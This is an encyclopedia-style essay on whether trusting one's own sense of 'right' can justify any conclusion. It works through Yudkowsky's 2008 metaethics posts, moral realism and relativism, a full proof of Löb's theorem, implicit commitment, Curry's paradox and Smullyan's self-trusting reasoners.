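# Self-referential justification in ethics: whether trusting one's own sense of "right" can license anything

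## What the worry is and where it was stated

Self-referential justification in ethics means supporting a moral conclusion by appealing to the reliability of the same judgement that reached it. The worry is that this makes justification too easy, because an agent who may assume that his own sense of right and wrong is accurate seems able to justify whatever conclusion it produces. The worry belongs to metaethics, which asks what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true.

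Suppose Dana has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but on Friday night she decides to stay at home instead. Her flatmate asks why that is all right. She answers, "I judge that staying at home is right. My moral judgement is accurate. So staying at home is right."

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But nothing in it concerns the promise, the friend or the move. It would work just as well for "going to help" or "selling my friend's furniture" as for "staying at home", provided Dana judged that act right. The premise about what she judges is true whenever she judges sincerely, so all the support for the conclusion must come from the premise that her judgement is accurate, which stays the same whatever the act. The friend could reason in the same way to the conclusion that Dana does wrong to stay at home. Unless "right" means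 something different for each of them, at least one of the two accuracy premises is false, and neither can find out which by going over the argument again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave a darker version in *Is Morality Given?*, a 2008 dialogue. One speaker, Obert, insists that he can't make murder right just by wanting to kill someone. Subhan, the sceptic, replies that if Obert did want to kill someone, he would claim to know that the murder was right, and would add that no change in his wishes could make it wrong. The vocabulary of objective morality is therefore no safeguard, since the murderer can use it too. Obert answers that if he said that, he would be wrong.

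Subhan is understandably exasperated that Obert won't explain what morality consists of or how he knows about it. But Obert's answer is a real one, because he judges the imagined murderer by the standards he holds now and never claims that whatever he might come to think would be true.

### Three levels of trust

A person can trust her moral judgement in at least three senses, and much of the confusion about self-trust comes from sliding between them.

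The most modest way to trust one's own sense of "right" is to make a first-order moral judgement, a judgement about a particular act or kind of act. Dana thinks that breaking her promise to a friend is wrong because the friend has hired a van and has nobody else to ask. She relies on her own judgement to the extent that she takes this to be true, as everyone with a moral opinion does. But her reasons are about the van and the friend, not her own reliability.

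Endorsement of a fixed method goes further. It is trust in a specified body of beliefs or rules that does not itself contain the statement of that trust. Suppose Dana writes her moral rules on a sheet of paper, and then writes on a separate card, "Everything that follows from the rules on that sheet is true." If a careful friend shows her that the rules forbid some act, the card now lets her conclude that the act is wrong without working through the steps herself. Her trust is misplaced if the rules are bad, but they forbid the same acts whether or not she trusts them, and anyone can inspect the sheet.

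Self-endorsement is the general claim that whatever one's own moral judgement concludes is true, where that judgement includes this claim. Dana now throws the card away and writes at the bottom of the sheet, "Everything that follows from this sheet is true." What follows from the sheet now depends partly on that line, so the line no longer refers to a fixed set of rules.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with calculators. An ordinary calculator, given 2 + 3, displays 5. A second calculator could work out what the first would display, perhaps by tracing its circuits, and it would also display 5. But a third calculator, whose task is to report what it itself displays when someone enters 2 + 3, would be correct whether it displayed 5 or 54.

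A person can easily move from trusting a fixed method to trusting herself without noticing. Suppose Dana reasons only by the rules on a sheet. Trusting the sheet and trusting herself then seem like the same thing. But once she adds her trust in the sheet to her beliefs, trusting everything she believes means trusting that endorsement as well as the rules, which goes beyond trusting the sheet.

### The 2008 exchange

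The worry took this shape in a series of blog posts by Yudkowsky known as the *Metaethics Sequence*, published mainly between 20 June and 22 August 2008. The relevant posts are "You Provably Can't Trust Yourself" and "No License To Be Human", two of the last three in the series, both from August.

By that point Yudkowsky had spent weeks defending an account on which "right" refers to a particular framework of values and moral arguments. He felt that he had failed to explain the difference between doing the right thing, doing the human thing and doing one's own thing. He thought this was because he had relied, without noticing, on a habit of keeping levels apart that he had learned from mathematical logic. A logician can safely take a trustworthy system of arithmetic and add the claim that everything provable in that system is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that makes the same claim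 about itself proves every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky concluded that people should believe something because of a specific argument within a specific framework, and never because they believe it.

A reader's comment summarized the lesson of the two posts as learning some things that are right while avoiding "self-right". The term seems to mean a standard of rightness that includes an assurance that it is correct.

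Yudkowsky was fairly careful about how much the logic proves about ethics. He presented the match between the theorem and the human case as an analogy, and he allowed that the theorem might not apply to people directly. He also admitted to an awkward case, in which people use induction (reasoning from past cases to new ones) to conclude that induction tends to work. He had been unable to show that this is inconsistent. His suggestion about moral agents is therefore less certain than the proof about formal systems in the same posts.

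Readers also raised the difficulty that a person's values determine which moral arguments persuade her, and those arguments then change her values. One commenter asked what happens if someone who learns two sets of facts in one order could end up with different values from someone who learns them in the reverse order. If that can happen, "whatever my judgement would conclude in the end" may not refer to a single standard. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said that extrapolating human morality yields one outcome.

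### Two things the worry is not

Overconfidence concerns how sure someone is, whereas self-endorsement concerns what they count as a reason. A magistrate who feels 95 per cent sure of her verdicts but gets 80 per cent of them right is overconfident, and can correct this by feeling less sure. A zealot may be wildly overconfident because of a scripture or a bad argument, without counting his own reliability among his reasons. And a diffident person can make Dana's mistake in a small way, by treating the fact that she reached a verdict as a fresh reason for it, on top of the reasons that led her to it. Lowering her confidence wouldn't remove that fault, because she would still be counting the same reasons twice.

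The worry is also unrelated to what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people behave less well after behaving well. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, found this effect mainly when others were watching.

### Realism, anti-realism and relativism

Whether Dana's accuracy premise could be true depends partly on what moral judgements are. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), compares the claim that Nigel ought to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Moral realists hold that both claims purport to report facts and are true if they get the facts right, and that at least some moral claims are true. Many realists add that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks.

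Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, builds that addition into the definition of realism, and so finds three ways of rejecting it. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements don't aim at truth in the first place: to call stealing wrong is more like voicing disapproval than describing anything. Error theorists hold that moral judgements do aim at truth and always miss, much as an atheist regards claims about what God wants. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think these depend on us. Joyce's example is a diamond. That it consists of carbon is so whatever people think, while its being worth $1,000 depends on what people will treat it as worth. (By Sayre-McCord's looser definition a non-objectivist can count as a realist. The two philosophers are drawing the boundary of a word in different places, and nothing much hangs on it as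 long as one knows which boundary is in use.)

Moral realism by itself gives Dana no assurance that her moral judgement is accurate. If moral facts are independent of our minds, then, as Joyce points out, everyone could be mistaken about them. Anti-realist theories affect her accuracy premise in different ways. Error theory makes it false, while noncognitivism leaves it unclear what the premise would mean, since accuracy normally requires something to be accurate about.

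Even under non-objectivism, which seems more favorable to Dana, her premise is true only if her own thinking makes acts right, rather than her community's thinking or that of a better-informed version of herself. In the diamond example, the price depends on what people think, but an owner who thinks his stone is worth $5,000 when everyone else would pay $1,000 is still mistaken about its price.

Relativism is a separate view. Chris Gowans, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), defines its metaethical form as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgements is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "Polygamy is wrong" might be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Gowans distinguishes this view from the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morality, and from the moral advice to tolerate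 those who disagree. The opposite of relativism is absolutism, not realism. Joyce imagines someone who thinks it is an objective fact about the universe that different castes have different duties. That person would be both a relativist and a realist.

Group relativism doesn't help Dana either. If her society's standards require people to keep promises of this kind, then her judgement is false relative to those standards, however sincere it is. She needs truth to be relative to the individual, a position often called subjectivism, as Gowans notes. Even that may not be enough, because a person can misjudge what her own convictions imply. If the standard is Dana's settled convictions, she can still get them wrong when she judges lazily on a Friday night.

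### Five claims under one slogan

"Trusting your own sense of right can license anything" may express any of these claims:

- Self-endorsement leads to contradictions, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it leads to every conclusion whatever.
- "Right" means "what I judge right", so whatever I judge right is right by definition.
- Believing that one has a duty is enough to create the duty.
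- A person can use her own moral beliefs to confirm that those beliefs are reliable.
- Any moral outlook that hangs together passes its own test, however repellent it may be.

The two claims would license very different amounts. If self-endorsement produces contradictions, Dana can derive anything, including that staying at home is right, that it is wrong, and that 2 + 2 = 5. If "right" is a matter of definition, it licenses only what she actually judges right. The claims are also in tension. Truths never entail a contradiction, so anyone who thinks self-endorsement is true by definition has to deny that it leads to one, or blame some other belief of Dana's.

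The claim that believing in a duty creates it is narrower. Suppose Dana mistakenly believes she promised to help on Saturday. If the claim is true, she now has a duty to turn up. But her belief doesn't determine what anyone else ought to do, and the claim doesn't change the meaning of "right". Arguments for or against it would have to draw on the nature of obligation and conscience.

Using moral beliefs to confirm themselves produces unearned confidence, though it doesn't directly license any act. Suppose Dana checks a hundred of her past verdicts against her moral sense, finds that they all agree with it, and concludes that her moral sense never errs. Her method of checking would be faulty even if all hundred verdicts happened to be true.

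The claim about coherence doesn't depend on such a tally. A slaveholder can adjust his principles and practices to each other until nothing in his outlook conflicts, and so can an abolitionist. If coherence is supposed to guarantee truth, these two cases refute the claim, at least if one moral truth holds for both people. The weaker claim that coherence is only part of what makes a belief reasonable to hold would take a different argument to refute.

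So answering one of the five does not answer the rest. For instance, even if someone showed that human beings can endorse their own judgement without contradiction, Dana's hundred agreements would still be no evidence that her moral sense is reliable.

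## What happens when a formal system asserts its own soundness

The claim that self-endorsement leads to contradictions comes from a theorem in mathematical logic about systems of arithmetic. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms that imply most familiar facts about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

PA has symbols for zero, for "the number after", and for addition and multiplication. Its axioms include "x + 0 = x" and "x plus the number after y is the number after x + y". These two are enough to work out 2 + 3. The second axiom makes 2 + 3 the number after 2 + 2, which is the number after 2 + 1, which is the number after 2 + 0. The first makes 2 + 0 equal to 2, so 2 + 3 is three steps up from 2, which is 5.

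PA also has axioms of induction. If 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property that PA's language can express, so the list of axioms is infinite, but a computer can check whether a given formula is on it.

A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a system can prove falsehoods without contradicting itself.

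### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

PA is about numbers, so claims about proofs can be stated in PA only if proofs are coded as numbers. Kurt Gödel introduced such a coding in 1931. He gave every formula and every proof its own number, much as a computer stores a text as a string of 0s and 1s that can be read as one long number. Checking whether a number n codes a correct proof of a formula A is then a calculation, and PA can prove the correct answer, whether it is yes or no.

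The sign □, usually read "box", stands for provability. □A is the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of A", or "A is provable" for short. (Strictly, □A contains the code number of A, not A itself.) □A is a sentence in PA's own language, and PA may or may not prove it. It is easily confused with "PA proves A", which is a statement a logician makes about PA from outside.

With this sign, we can come close to stating in arithmetic that PA is sound. To state it in a single sentence, we would need a word for "true" that covers all of PA's sentences, and Alfred Tarski showed that PA cannot define one. Logicians instead use a separate conditional for each sentence A, □A → A, which means "if A is provable, then A".

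### Löb's theorem and its proof

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Does PA prove it? There seems to be nothing to go on. If PA proves the sentence then it is true, and if PA doesn't then it is false, and neither answer looks absurd. Martin Löb settled the question in 1955 by proving something much more general:

**If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.**

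Henkin's sentence satisfies the condition by construction, so PA proves it. But Löb's theorem also limits what PA can prove about its own soundness. For a sentence about numbers that nobody has settled, PA proves "if this sentence has a proof in PA, it is true" only if PA proves the sentence itself.

The proof needs three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, explains why PA meets them:

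- **P1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A. The proof of A has a code number, and PA can check that this number codes a proof of A.
- **P2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Someone who has a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A can write one after the other and add B as the last line.
- **P3.** PA proves □A → □□A. This is P1 carried out inside PA: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. Writing out the argument takes about a dozen pages.

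It also needs a way to make a sentence refer to itself. For any property of sentences that PA can express, Gödel's method, the diagonal lemma, produces a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "this sentence has the property". The sentence refers to itself by describing a calculation whose result is its own code number, because the number itself would be too long to fit in the sentence.

Now suppose that PA proves □A → A for some sentence A. Let L be a sentence that amounts to "if L is provable, then A". PA then proves each of these lines:

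1. L ↔ (□L → A). The diagonal lemma provides L, and this line records what it means.
2. L → (□L → A). This is one half of line 1: if L holds, then A follows from L's being provable.
3. □(L → (□L → A)). PA has just proved line 2, so by P1 it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □L → □(□L → A). By P2, if L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then A".
5. □L → (□□L → □A). Another use of P2: if L is provable, and it is also provable that L is provable, then A is provable.
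6. □L → □□L. This is P3 applied to L, and it supplies the extra condition in line 5.
7. □L → □A. Lines 5 and 6 together: if L is provable, then so is A.
8. □A → A. This is the assumption.
9. □L → A. Lines 7 and 8 together: if L is provable, then A.
10. L. Line 9 is exactly what L amounts to, so by line 1 PA has proved L.
11. □L. PA has proved L, so by P1 it proves that L is provable.
12. A. This follows from lines 9 and 11.

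The assumption comes in only at line 8, where it allows the move from "A is provable" to A. The earlier lines hold for any A, including false ones, and are harmless because they only connect one claim about provability with another.

Nobody disputes the result in classical logic. PA proves its own version of it, □(□A → A) → □A, and Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that this principle, with P1, P2 and ordinary propositional logic, yields every general law of provability in PA. Computers have also checked related theorems, work that *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) traces back to Shankar in 1986.

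### The case of 0 = 1

Let A be "0 = 1". The assumption at line 8 becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which seems like a minimal claim of soundness. Since PA proves that 0 is not 1, the assumption is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), "0 = 1 is not provable", the usual way to express PA's consistency in arithmetic.

L now amounts to "if L is provable, then 0 = 1", or more simply "L is not provable". At line 10 the system proves L. At line 11 it proves that L is provable, and at line 12 it proves 0 = 1. From there it can prove any sentence B, such as "2 + 3 = 54". Since it has proved 0 = 1, it can prove "0 = 1 or B". It also proves that 0 is not 1, so it can prove B.

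A system that meets the derivability conditions and proves its own consistency is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a special case of Löb's theorem.

### PA, PA+1 and Self-PA

PA+1 has all the axioms of PA and, for every sentence A, the further axiom "if PA proves A, then A". The twelve lines show why this isn't self-trust in disguise. Yudkowsky anticipated that objection, which rests on the fact that PA+1 contains all of PA. Suppose someone tries to use the lines to prove 0 = 1 in PA+1, with □ still meaning "provable in PA". Lines 1 to 7 are theorems of PA, so PA+1 has them as well. Line 8 is one of the new axioms, and lines 9 and 10 follow. But the argument stops at line 11, which would need a proof of L in PA. The only available proof relies on line 8, which PA lacks.

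If □ means "provable in PA+1" throughout, the argument gets stuck earlier, at line 8, because PA+1 has no axioms about what PA+1 proves.

If everything PA proves is true, then the axioms added to form PA+1 are true, and so is everything PA+1 proves. PA+1 also proves more than PA does, including that PA never proves 0 = 1, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. Adding the soundness of PA+1 gives PA+2, and so on. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes a similar series for set theory, in which each system adds the consistency of the one before. Even a system that combines a whole series like this doesn't prove its own consistency, unless it is inconsistent.

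Self-PA has the axioms of PA and, for every sentence A, the axiom "if Self-PA proves A, then A". It is a formal counterpart of what the logician Raymond Smullyan called a conceited reasoner, who believes that none of his beliefs is false. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how anyone could build such a system, since its axioms have to mention the system they belong to. Another reader answered with a construction that asserts consistency, which is weaker than soundness. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence Φ that PA proves equivalent to "PA together with Φ is consistent". Adding Φ to PA as an axiom produces a system that proves its own consistency in one step, so by Gödel's second theorem the system is inconsistent.

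Φ is also false, because it amounts to the claim that the system containing it is consistent, and that system is inconsistent. By contrast, the axioms of PA+1 are true if PA is sound.

The same device yields Self-PA, in which line 8 is an axiom for every A, so every A is a theorem. Volker Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a shorter proof of the inconsistency that uses only P1. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "G is not provable", where "provable" and □ now refer to provability in Self-PA. If G is provable, then G is false. But by the soundness axiom for G, if G is provable, then G is true. So G is not provable. Self-PA can carry out this argument, and its conclusion is equivalent to G, so Self-PA proves G. By P1 it also proves that G is provable, which contradicts G. Changing P2 or P3 therefore won't make a system consistent if it asserts its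 soundness for every sentence.

Yudkowsky's calculators match the three systems fairly well. The ordinary calculator that works out 2 + 3 corresponds to PA. The calculator that works out what the ordinary one will display corresponds to PA+1, and it could sometimes be quicker, if someone can prove that a shortcut always gives the same answer. The calculator that reports its own display corresponds only loosely to Self-PA, because it would be correct whether it displayed 5 or 54 but displays only one of them, while Self-PA proves both 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 54. Henkin's sentence is arguably a better match for this calculator, since either answer seems to fit it too until Löb's theorem shows that the sentence is provable.

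### True, but not provable from inside

Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove □A → A ("if PA proves A, then A is true") only when it already proves A. It doesn't show that PA is unsound or that any of these conditionals is false. If PA is sound, □A → A is true for every A. When PA proves A, A is true, and so is the conditional. When PA doesn't prove A, the "if" part is false, and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true in this logic.

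PA does not disprove its own soundness either. If PA is consistent, it also cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in PA. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence is unprovable would prove PA consistent.

PA's inability to prove its own consistency is less of a loss than it sounds, because such a proof would be no evidence that PA is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Someone who doubts PA needs reasons from outside it.

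PA does prove something weaker. For any particular number n and sentence A, it proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A". If n does code a proof of A, then PA proves A, and the conditional follows. If n doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't, and the conditional again follows. Gödel suggested this principle in 1938, as Sergei Artemov (2026) recounts in *Provability of Consistency*. PA still cannot in general prove "if some number codes a proof of A, then A".

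In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), Artemov uses the gap between particular proofs and proofs in general to argue that PA can establish its own consistency. He describes a procedure that takes any PA proof and constructs a second PA proof that the first contains no contradiction, and PA proves that this procedure always works. PA still doesn't prove the single sentence ¬□(0 = 1), so Löb's theorem stands, and the method fails for the system that adds this sentence to PA.

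### Does accepting PA commit one to its soundness?

A mathematician who accepts PA would sound odd if she said she had no opinion on whether it was consistent. But its consistency doesn't follow from its axioms, so accepting a theory seems to commit a person to more than the theory proves. The philosopher Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis and argued against it.

Dean objects that some theories are "epistemically stable". Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, explains that a theory is stable in this sense if a person can have a coherent reason for accepting it that doesn't oblige her to accept anything it leaves unproved. Dean's most interesting example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures exactly those truths that one can see from a grasp of the natural numbers alone. The consistency sentence for PA is, on its face, a complicated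 statement about numbers. To see that it is true, one has to read it as a coded statement about proofs, and that takes concepts from outside arithmetic. Someone who shares Isaacson's view may well believe that PA is consistent, but accepting PA doesn't oblige her to believe it.

In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), Łełyk and Nicolai review their argument that the commitment follows from two innocent-looking principles. Invariance holds that if two sets of axioms demonstrably prove the same things, accepting either carries the same commitments. Reflection holds that if every one of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is demonstrably among a person's axioms, she is committed to "for every x, A(x)".

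For each number n, PA proves the conditional from above, "if n codes a proof of A, then A", so adding all these conditionals as axioms does not change what PA can prove. By Reflection, a person with this longer list of axioms is committed to the general statement "for every x, if x codes a proof of A, then A", which is □A → A. By Invariance, a person with the original list is also committed to it.

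Either principle alone can hold without taking a person beyond what her theory already proves. Together they take her beyond it, so Dean's side has to reject at least one. Reflection looks like the better one to reject, because it goes from every instance to the general statement, a step PA cannot take here. A follower of Isaacson can also say that noticing which sentences are on a list of axioms is already thinking about proofs, not numbers.

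Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) gives a different argument, based on certainty. In Brauer's sense, a person is mathematically certain of something if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose she is certain of some axioms but doubts "if the axioms prove A, then A". Then she must have grounds to take seriously a situation in which the axioms prove A and A is false. At least one axiom would also be false in that situation, but she has no grounds for doubting any of them, so she has no grounds for doubting the conditional either.

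Brauer requires that the person accept the theory under a fixed description of its axioms. This condition blocks Dean's other example, the finitist, who on one account can accept each axiom of a certain weak arithmetic but cannot grasp the whole of it. The condition is also in some tension with Invariance, because a person might accept one list of axioms and doubt an equivalent one. In response to Isaacson, Brauer concedes that a very clever animal might reason with PA's axioms but lack a general concept of proof, and so be in no position to accept PA's soundness. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have the concept.

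Brauer's argument implies that nobody can be mathematically certain that a list of axioms that a computer could generate captures all and only what is mathematically certain. Anyone who was certain of this could also be certain that the list is consistent. But the list doesn't prove its own consistency, so it would be incomplete. The argument probably doesn't extend to theories that a person merely has good reason to believe. Brauer's reason is that a version for ordinary justification would imply that nobody could ever justifiably believe an inconsistent theory, which is a demanding standard for justification.

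Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On his account, people who accept PA quickly adopt a theory of truth as well, construct an informal proof that PA is sound, and then forget that they added anything. He also worries that such commitments can lead to inconsistency. One of his examples starts with arithmetic plus some plausible rules for the word "true", a system that proves no more about numbers than PA does. If one adds a statement that the system is sound, then a statement that the resulting system is sound, and so on, everything each finite stage proves about numbers is true. But combining all the finite stages and adding a statement that the combined system is sound produces an inconsistent system. If accepting the starting system commits a person to all the later stages, it commits her to everything. Halbach doesn't treat this as decisive, since a defender can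 deny that the starting system was reasonable.

Halbach and Brauer may disagree less than they appear to, because Brauer admits that the concept of proof has to come from outside PA, and Halbach objects to unacknowledged additions of just this kind. Their remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as "accepting PA". The answer doesn't affect Löb's theorem. A person who accepts that PA is sound, whether PA committed her to that belief or she added it herself, now holds the axioms of PA+1, which assert the soundness of PA but not of her enlarged set of beliefs.

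### Curry's paradox and Priest's dissent

Löb's proof closely resembles a notorious fallacy, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* illustrates with an argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "Santa Claus exists if S is true". Suppose that S is true. Then Santa Claus exists if S is true, and since S is true by supposition, Santa Claus exists. This shows only that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

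This is Curry's paradox, which the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Replacing "true" with "provable" and "Santa Claus exists" with A gives the outline of Löb's proof. Graham Priest, a philosopher at the City University of New York, explains the parallel in an essay for *Inference* (2021). Both arguments use modus ponens, the step from "if B then A" and B to A, and contraction, the step from "if B, then if B then A" to "if B then A". Line 7 of the twelve lines uses contraction implicitly, because it relies twice on the supposition that L is provable but mentions it only once.

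Logicians usually accept Löb's proof and reject Curry's argument. The logical steps are the same, so the fault must lie in the assumption in Curry's argument that every sentence is true exactly when things are as it says. On the standard account, which goes back to Tarski, this principle holds only for limited classes of sentences.

Priest thinks this treats two different cases as alike. Those who restrict the principle about truth hold that some of its instances are not true, whereas every instance of "if A is provable, then A" is true. To prove something is to establish it, so these conditionals seem to hold by the meaning of "prove". An axiom system for arithmetic is supposed to capture the truths of arithmetic, and Priest sees no good reason why it should leave these out. If a system includes them all without proving everything, Löb's proof must fail in it, and the failure can only lie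 in contraction or modus ponens.

Little is known about arithmetic without contraction, and Priest suspects that many standard results would be lost, so giving up contraction may not be the gentler option it seems. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) describes a set theory by Vyacheslav Grishin that keeps the naive principle that every property determines a set, and stays consistent because its logic lacks contraction. When Grishin added the ordinary principle that sets with the same members are identical, the system could prove contraction.

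Priest prefers to give up modus ponens. Some systems of arithmetic are built on logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. These systems prove every truth about the natural numbers and also "if A is provable, then A" for every A. They also prove some contradictions, including both Gödel's sentence and its negation, but they don't prove every sentence.

Priest is right that the collapse of Self-PA depends on assuming classical logic. But his solution removes most of the soundness claim's value. We want "if A is provable, then A" so that we can get from "A is provable" to A, and that step is modus ponens. Priest's systems prove the soundness claim for every sentence, but modus ponens is not generally valid in them, so we can't generally use the claim to draw conclusions.

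## Whether the logical result applies to a person's moral judgement

Löb's theorem is about systems of axioms, whereas Dana is a person who forgets things, changes her mind and fails to notice much of what follows from her beliefs. To apply the theorem to her, we have to replace "the system proves A" with "she believes A" and check how much of the argument still holds. Smullyan made this replacement in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987), in which idealized reasoners visit an island of knights, who make only true statements, and knaves, who make only false ones.

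### The conceited reasoner

Smullyan's conceited reasoner believes that whatever he comes to believe is true. Suppose he knows elementary logic and comes across the sentence "You will never believe this sentence." (In the book a native tells him, "You will never believe that I'm a knight", which has the same effect.) He reasons: "If the sentence is false, I will believe it at some point. But whatever I believe is true, so the sentence would also be true. It can't be both, so it must be true."

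He now believes the sentence, which makes it false. He reached this false belief by assuming that he never believes anything false. Without that assumption, he would have had no reason to accept the sentence.

A false belief doesn't by itself make the reasoner inconsistent. He believes the sentence, but because he has accepted that he will never believe it, he also believes that he doesn't. Smullyan calls this condition "peculiar" and doubts that a real person could be in it, but it is logically possible for someone who doesn't notice his own beliefs. The reasoner becomes inconsistent if, whenever he believes something, he also believes that he believes it. He then believes both that he believes the sentence and that he doesn't, and any statement follows from that contradiction.

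If he also knows that he notices his beliefs and draws conclusions from them, and he accepts that the sentence is true exactly when he never believes it, then a much weaker assumption is enough to make him contradict himself: the belief that he never will. This is the counterpart of Gödel's second theorem.

Always being right does not in itself have this effect. Smullyan imagines Paul, who never believes anything false, and a native who says, "Paul will never believe that I'm a knight." If Paul believed that the native was a knight, the native's statement would be false and so would Paul's belief. So Paul never believes it, and the native is a knight. Anyone who knows that Paul is always right can work this out, but Paul can't, and he never decides what the native is. His friends can consistently believe that he is never wrong. If he believed it too, he could follow their reasoning, and he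 would then be wrong about the native.

### A moral version of the argument

Another of Smullyan's puzzles is closer to Löb's theorem. A doctor tells a man with rheumatism that a cure on the island will work if he believes it will. The man trusts the doctor, but he has no evidence that he will ever believe in the cure. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." From this he reasons his way to believing that the cure will work, and if the doctor was right, it does.

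We can put a moral claim in place of the cure. Let J(A) mean "my moral reasoning concludes A", and let A be "breaking my promise is right". Dana thinks her moral reasoning is accurate, so she accepts "if J(A), then A". Let S be the sentence "If I ever judge this sentence correct, then breaking my promise is right." Dana can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose I judge S correct. Then I judge that if J(S), then A, because that is what S means.
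2. I will also notice that I have judged S correct, so I will judge that J(S).
3. From these two judgements I will conclude A. So if J(S), then J(A).
4. My moral reasoning is accurate: if J(A), then A. So if J(S), then A.
5. That is exactly what S means, so S is correct.
6. I have now judged S correct. So, by line 4, breaking my promise is right.

Dana's argument on Friday night at least needed the premise that she judged staying at home to be right. This one reaches a verdict about the promise without assuming any. If she accepts "if J(A), then A" for every A, the same six lines also prove that breaking the promise is wrong and that 2 + 2 = 5.

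The man with rheumatism had some evidence for his conditional, because his doctor had told him that the belief would bring about the cure. Dana's only ground for hers is general confidence in her own reasoning. Had she already concluded on other grounds that breaking the promise was right, the conditional would have been harmless, since "if J(A), then A" follows from A. Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if he accepts conditionals of this kind only for propositions he already believes. In his terms, Löb's theorem shows that every reasoner with enough self-awareness and enough self-referential sentences is modest. (An inconsistent reasoner is modest too, but only because he believes everything.)

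Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, apply the theorem to policies that certify claims such as "this model is safe". They state that if a policy can prove "if I endorse this claim, then it is true", the policy will endorse the claim. This is Löb's theorem, and it holds under the usual conditions, but their proof of it is invalid. They derive "if the policy endorses the claim, then the policy endorses the claim", observe that this is trivially true, and conclude that the policy endorses the claim. One could prove anything that way. Their proof also never uses a self-referential sentence like S, which the real argument can't do without. (Elsewhere in the paper a proof contains the aside "I need to recall carefully".)

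Alpay and Alakkad's warning about such policies also covers two different dangers. If a claim comes true because the policy endorses it, as with the rheumatism cure, endorsing it may do harm but isn't a factual mistake. Certifying a model doesn't make it safe, so a policy that certifies one without evidence may endorse a false claim. They recommend that policies require independent justification for claims, which is sensible with or without the theorem.

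### Do real people meet the conditions?

Dana's six lines depend on four conditions:

- Her beliefs are closed under logic, meaning that she believes whatever follows from them.
- She is aware of her own conclusions.
- She accepts self-referential sentences such as S as things she can reason about.
- She accepts "if J(A), then A", and accepts it for every A if the argument is to justify everything.

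Nobody fully meets the first condition. Smullyan admits that believing every logical truth would require something like immortality. But the argument takes only six short steps, and Dana can follow it if we can. She differs from a formal system mainly in how she responds to a contradiction. A system that proves one goes on to prove everything, but a person who notices one usually gives something up. Smullyan says that he and his readers would start to doubt the rules of the island at that point, and he has to stipulate that his reasoner keeps believing them. So the argument shows what Dana's assumption commits her to, but it is a poor prediction of what she would go on to believe.

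People are imperfectly aware of their own conclusions too. A commenter on *Strange Loops*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that humans have rather poor models of themselves and stop after a few rounds of thinking about their own thinking. That seems right, but the argument needs very few rounds. Line 2 requires Dana to realize that if she judged S correct, she would know that she had. People often make predictions like this, such as "If I decide to leave him, I'll know."

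The condition about self-reference offers a more promising way out. Smullyan advises a reasoner who wants to avoid trouble to refuse to believe the rules of the island, so that the native's remark commits him to nothing. A system of arithmetic has no such option, because its self-referential sentences are ordinary statements about numbers and their equivalences are theorems. But Dana could say that S is a trick and decline to reason about it.

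But her refusal seems hard to justify. Suppose her flatmate writes on a card, "If Dana ever judges the sentence on this card correct, then breaking her promise is right." Dana understands every word. If she never judges the sentence correct, it is true, at least in the logician's sense of "if". If she does judge it correct, it is true if breaking the promise is right and false otherwise. So the sentence causes no paradox unless we also assume that Dana's judgement is never wrong. If she rejects the card to protect that assumption, there is already a sentence she understands but does not trust herself to judge.

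Few people accept "if J(A), then A" for every A. Almost everyone remembers changing their mind about some moral question. If Dana used to think it was fine to read her sister's letters and now thinks it was wrong all along, she can see without Löb's theorem that her past and present judgements can't both be true.

Still, line 4 uses the conditional for only one A, and a single conditional is easy to accept without much thought. A careful person might say, "If I end up deciding that it's right to break this promise, then it will be right." This is harmless if she means that she is careful and will probably get it right. But if she takes it as a premise without exceptions, it is enough to justify breaking the promise. Limiting her self-trust to verdicts on particular acts doesn't help, because A is such a verdict. She would instead have to limit which reasoning counts as reaching a verdict.

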